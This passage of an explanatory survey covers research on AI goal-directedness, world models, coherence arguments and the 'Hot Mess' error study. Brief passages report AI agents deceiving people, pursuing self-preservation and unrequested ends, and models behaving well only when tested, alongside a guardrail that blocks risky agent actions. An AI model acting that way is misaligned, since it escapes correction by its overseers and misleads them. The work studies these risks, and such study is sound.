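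Some of this apparent drift may come from models misunderstanding their instructions. After taking over from GPT-4o mini in the goal-switching test, models often invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models had recovered fully in other settings. But in the pressure test, GPT-5-mini's problem disappeared once it was told explicitly that the budget included stocks already held, so it had apparently been pursuing the goal as it understood it. A hospital version of the simulation also suggested that the effect of inheriting another model's behaviour depends strongly on the setting.

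### Whose description of the goal?

In all these tests, researchers first name a goal or a set of possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this makes an objective measure impossible. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. One can always add another condition to the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit the goal with or without it. On their view, a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

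They also object to treating an agent as if it acted alone. If two mice compete for the cheese and the first moves away from it, the second has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects of the first. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow very quickly and require assumptions about how much each agent knows.

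Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

This experiment is weak evidence against the studies of game-playing networks and language models, because those studies examined activations while a network worked on a particular problem, not the raw parameters of many separate networks. In the Sokoban network, Bush and colleagues found plans in the activations and changed the agent's route by editing them.

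The argument about descriptions is more serious, but researchers can accept much of it and still measure goal-directedness. A tower's height is a result they get only if they choose to measure towers, yet two researchers who make that choice will get the same result. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness. Further tests can also rule out some descriptions. Replacing the cheese with another kind would show whether the mouse wanted that particular piece, and using blue doors would show whether Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent was seeking doors or red things. No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative description, but the same is true of most scientific claims about causes.

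Rajcic and Søgaard concede that Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability could deal with some of their problem cases, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move. They are also open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They propose observing agents in realistic simulations, with other agents present, and looking for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal.

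### The same choices from different beliefs

Even if everyone agrees on an agent's goal, its past behaviour may not reveal what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an idealised agent that always takes the action its world model rates best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it.

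In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Its goal is to make as many patients as possible healthy. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of the observed patients have one particular level. Doctors then want to use the system for patients taking another drug, which gives everyone that level. Two different world models fit all the earlier data:

| Patients | Healthy with A | Healthy with B | Choice |
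|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The models differ about the 60% of patients who had a different blood pressure, because nobody saw how they would respond at the new level. Treatment B worked for all the observed patients who had the new level, so it could help 40% to 100% of the new patients. Treatment A worked for half of them, so it could help 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't tell which treatment the system will prefer.

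If 90% of the observed patients had already been at that level, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90 to 100% for B and 45 to 55% for A, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. An observer can therefore predict choices from past behaviour when the new situation is similar enough to the old one. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any of its options.

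The ranges widen if the system has learned a goal that only correlates with health. If observers know nothing about how that goal relates to health, they can't predict anything about the system's choices in the new setting.

These results limit what an observer can infer from a fixed record of behaviour. A researcher can often test the system under new conditions, or examine its internal representations for evidence about which world model it uses. Arghal and colleagues' decoded maps are an early attempt at the second approach. In the medical example, the system has the same goal under both world models and only its beliefs about the treatments differ, so an unexpected choice in a new situation does not by itself show that an agent's goal has changed.

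## Does competence force a model to have a world model or goals of its own?

In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, the system had one goal, and two different world models fitted all its choices. An observer who can set an agent many different goals learns much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well at enough multi-step goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. The agent must therefore have learned a world model, whatever its design or training.

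An older, much weaker argument makes a similar claim about goals. It holds that any sufficiently competent system will act as if it maximised a utility function, and will therefore pursue goals.

### Betting on a door

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows its current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state never changes. A world model here is a list of these probabilities.

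A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer a choice, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer for a maintenance robot. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it has to reach at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans or has consistent preferences.

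Suppose that a door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to work out this figure from a robot's choices.

1. The observer picks a number r and gives the robot an either-or goal for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times.
2. The robot can't change the odds, so it does best by committing to the likelier result.
3. The robot's action shows which result it has committed to. The observer then repeats the question with a different r.

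A perfect robot bets on "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and switches when r reaches 7. From this, the observer can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, a switch at 70 would put P between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state and action produces the whole world model.

A less competent robot may switch at the wrong place, which makes the estimate rougher. Richens and colleagues prove that

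error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the model's error is 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and under 0.01 at depth 10,001. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small differences in the odds add up over many repetitions and change which bet is better. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 10,001 must have a model accurate to about 0.02. An agent's model can still be inaccurate about rare events, though. When P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times P.

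The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If the next state has to meet the goal, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions work 60% and 50% of the time or 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the choices are perfect.

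The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

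### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A stored table with the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. Someone could calculate the odds from such a table, but an agent using it would only look up actions, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a network searches.

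The theorem also applies only to agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, so it doesn't cover a chess network that only tries to win, however well it plays. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent that has to cope with changes to its environment must learn causes as well as probabilities. Knowing that a falling barometer and rain go together is enough for planning a picnic, but it doesn't tell you whether breaking the barometer would keep the rain away.

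The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view of internal models. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, divided a robot's control system into parallel parts that each linked perception directly to action, with no central model for them to share. His robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, the world is its own best model. (Brooks later complained, in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical perspective, that critics took him to want "absolutely no representation".)

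His robots and the theorem are compatible. A robot that steers away from obstacles needs to look only a step or so ahead, so the theorem doesn't require it to encode the probability of any outcome. If it could also carry out long tasks on request, its policy would have to contain a world model, but that model could be spread across all the robot's parts.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and they see this as a reason to build explicit world models into AI systems, as LeCun proposes. But their result could equally justify leaving them out, because if a network trained without a built-in world model has to acquire one to become competent, engineers don't need to supply it. Building one in might still save data or make the system easier to inspect, though the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

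### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style network trained on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", with no rules and no picture of the board. There are far too many possible games to memorise. Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which the lists don't include, so the network can predict moves better if it keeps track of the board.

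The network kept track of the board. Researchers could use probes to read the position from its activations, and when they edited those activations, the predicted moves changed as if the discs had changed colour.

People use "world model" to mean several things. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes it to mean a representation or mapping of a world, whereas Richens and colleagues mean something that predicts the effects of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists more uses, including video generators and learned simulators. The Othello network fits the first meaning best, although it must also have learned something about how moves flip discs to keep its representation of the board up to date.

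Othello-GPT's training did not reward winning. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the training games consisted of randomly chosen legal moves. A network that predicts such games perfectly gives a terrible move the same probability as a winning one. It represents the board accurately but has no preference between positions and no procedure for comparing lines of play. In an A* maze solver, the map, the exit and the search are also separate parts of the code, so a programmer can move the exit without changing the map.

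### Sure losses

The argument about goals starts with a trader whose preferences are circular. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay £1 for each swap it likes. It starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again and is £3 poorer.

One condition of the utility theorem in Russell and Song's slides is that preferences aren't circular. Coherence arguments use theorems of this kind to predict how advanced AI will behave. The reasoning is that a very capable system shouldn't accept sure losses, so it should act like a utility maximiser and therefore be goal-directed.

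In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejected the last step, arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function can assign 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. A robot that spins on the spot until its battery runs out therefore maximises a utility function that values spinning. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum post, reconstructs Shah's reasoning that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises one but not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

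This works even for the trader. If its utility function gives 1 to making exactly those three swaps and 0 to anything else, the trader got what it wanted for £3, like someone who pays for a fairground ride that ends where it began.

One reply is to restrict what the utility function can refer to. If only the final fruit and bank balance count, the trader has lost £3 for nothing. Another reply is to allow only simple functions, which excludes one that lists every movement a robot makes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness needs a restriction for the same reason.

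With these restrictions, coherence does rule out some behaviour. But the restrictions assume that the system's preferences concern the state of the world, or something simple, which is a large part of what the argument was meant to establish. Avoiding sure losses doesn't require such preferences, so the argument needs some other reason to expect them.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence pushes systems towards pursuing goals. This seems more promising, because training can provide that pressure. If developers reward a trading program for profit, it will probably stop making circular trades that lose money. But this only makes the program consistent where inconsistency lowers its reward, which is no reason to expect a single goal behind everything it does.

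Richens and colleagues note that this type of theorem can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that acts at random. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it requires the agent to succeed at goals that somebody else chose. For the same reason, it can't show that the agent has goals of its own. The agent receives each goal as an input, like a prompt, and doesn't need a permanent goal to pursue it.

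### Capable predictors without goals

If a system can have a world model without having goals of its own, developers could try to build very capable predictors that aren't agents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They recommend it as a precaution, citing experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that their operators hadn't specified, such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would help human researchers and serve as a guardrail for any agents that people build anyway. For example, a program could use it to estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

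Such proposals need an accurate model of the world, and agents may become capable before anyone has one. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agents themselves, since their theorem implies that better agents contain better models. The idea is appealing, but a 20-state environment is far simpler than the real world.

A practical objection is that a good predictor needs little added to become an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined objective, with no further data. A user could therefore ask Scientist AI what several actions would each lead to, and have a short program carry out the best one. The same step turned Karnofsky's tool into an agent. Companies are also under a lot of commercial pressure to take this step. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post mainly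 about a different question, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all working hard to build systems that solve very hard problems over long periods.

These objections make it doubtful that people would build only predictors, but they don't show that a capable predictor must have goals. Someone could still use a predictor as a guardrail if everyone else built agents.

### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

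If a capable model did have a wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern by running models on the same tasks many times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Their main measure, error incoherence, is variance divided by error. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means that its mistakes are almost all inconsistent. For a program that either passes or fails one software test, the figures are:

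| Attempts passed | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included 500 programming problems and questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question and used a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

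Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The attempts with above-median reasoning had clearly more incoherent errors, though accuracy was about the same. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers from one attempt to the next, which is hard to square with a settled wish to stay on. (The researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable.)

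The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

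Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 75%, but averaging 32 independent answers would cut the variance to about 0.009 and the incoherence to 9%. An agent can't average over actions it can't undo. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

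### Objections to the "hot mess"

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the measure. Error incoherence is a ratio, so it can be close to 1 when both kinds of error are tiny, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The table above shows the problem. On a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves without becoming perfect must become more "incoherent". That effect can't explain the result for long programming tasks, though, because models did worse on those.

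The post also argues that the paper's claims about size were selective. For Gemma3, another family of models, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. In the bowl experiment, the small networks were biased because they could not follow the path, which is weak evidence about capable systems with wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that they had overstated some implications for alignment. Their revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent", and they now call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

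*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this result could come from the questions. There may be a plausible short argument for only one of the four options, but longer arguments for several. Longer attempts would then vary more regardless of which model wrote them, and comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

Inconsistent errors can also have different causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes losing track of information, never looking for it, and having the wrong values. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the model acts. If this fixes the mistake, the model had lost track. Nobody has reported trying this on the paper's data, but it would help distinguish a lapse from a wrong goal.

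The study's largest limitation is that its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers don't think training had rewarded wrong ones. They say bias could dominate as models improve if the training objective were badly specified. The study therefore provides some evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically makes failures look purposeful, but much less about models whose training rewarded the wrong thing or models that behave well whenever they might be in a test.

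### Ends that nobody set

In tests during 2026, AI agents kept working towards ends that nobody had set for them. The prompt therefore doesn't determine everything an agent pursues, and an agent can keep up an unrequested course of action over many steps. The tests don't establish where these ends came from. An agent may have taken a sub-goal of its task too far, repeated a habit that earned reward in training, or played a character that would behave this way.

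A lasting goal of the agent's own should persist through changes that would remove these other causes. Researchers could give the agent an unrelated task in which the same end is available but doesn't help, change its persona, and repeat each version many times. If the agent pursued the same end throughout, especially when this hurt its performance on the assigned task, a lasting goal would explain its behaviour much better than a sub-goal or a role. If the end changed with the task, the agent could still cause harm, but there would be little reason to think it had a lasting goal.
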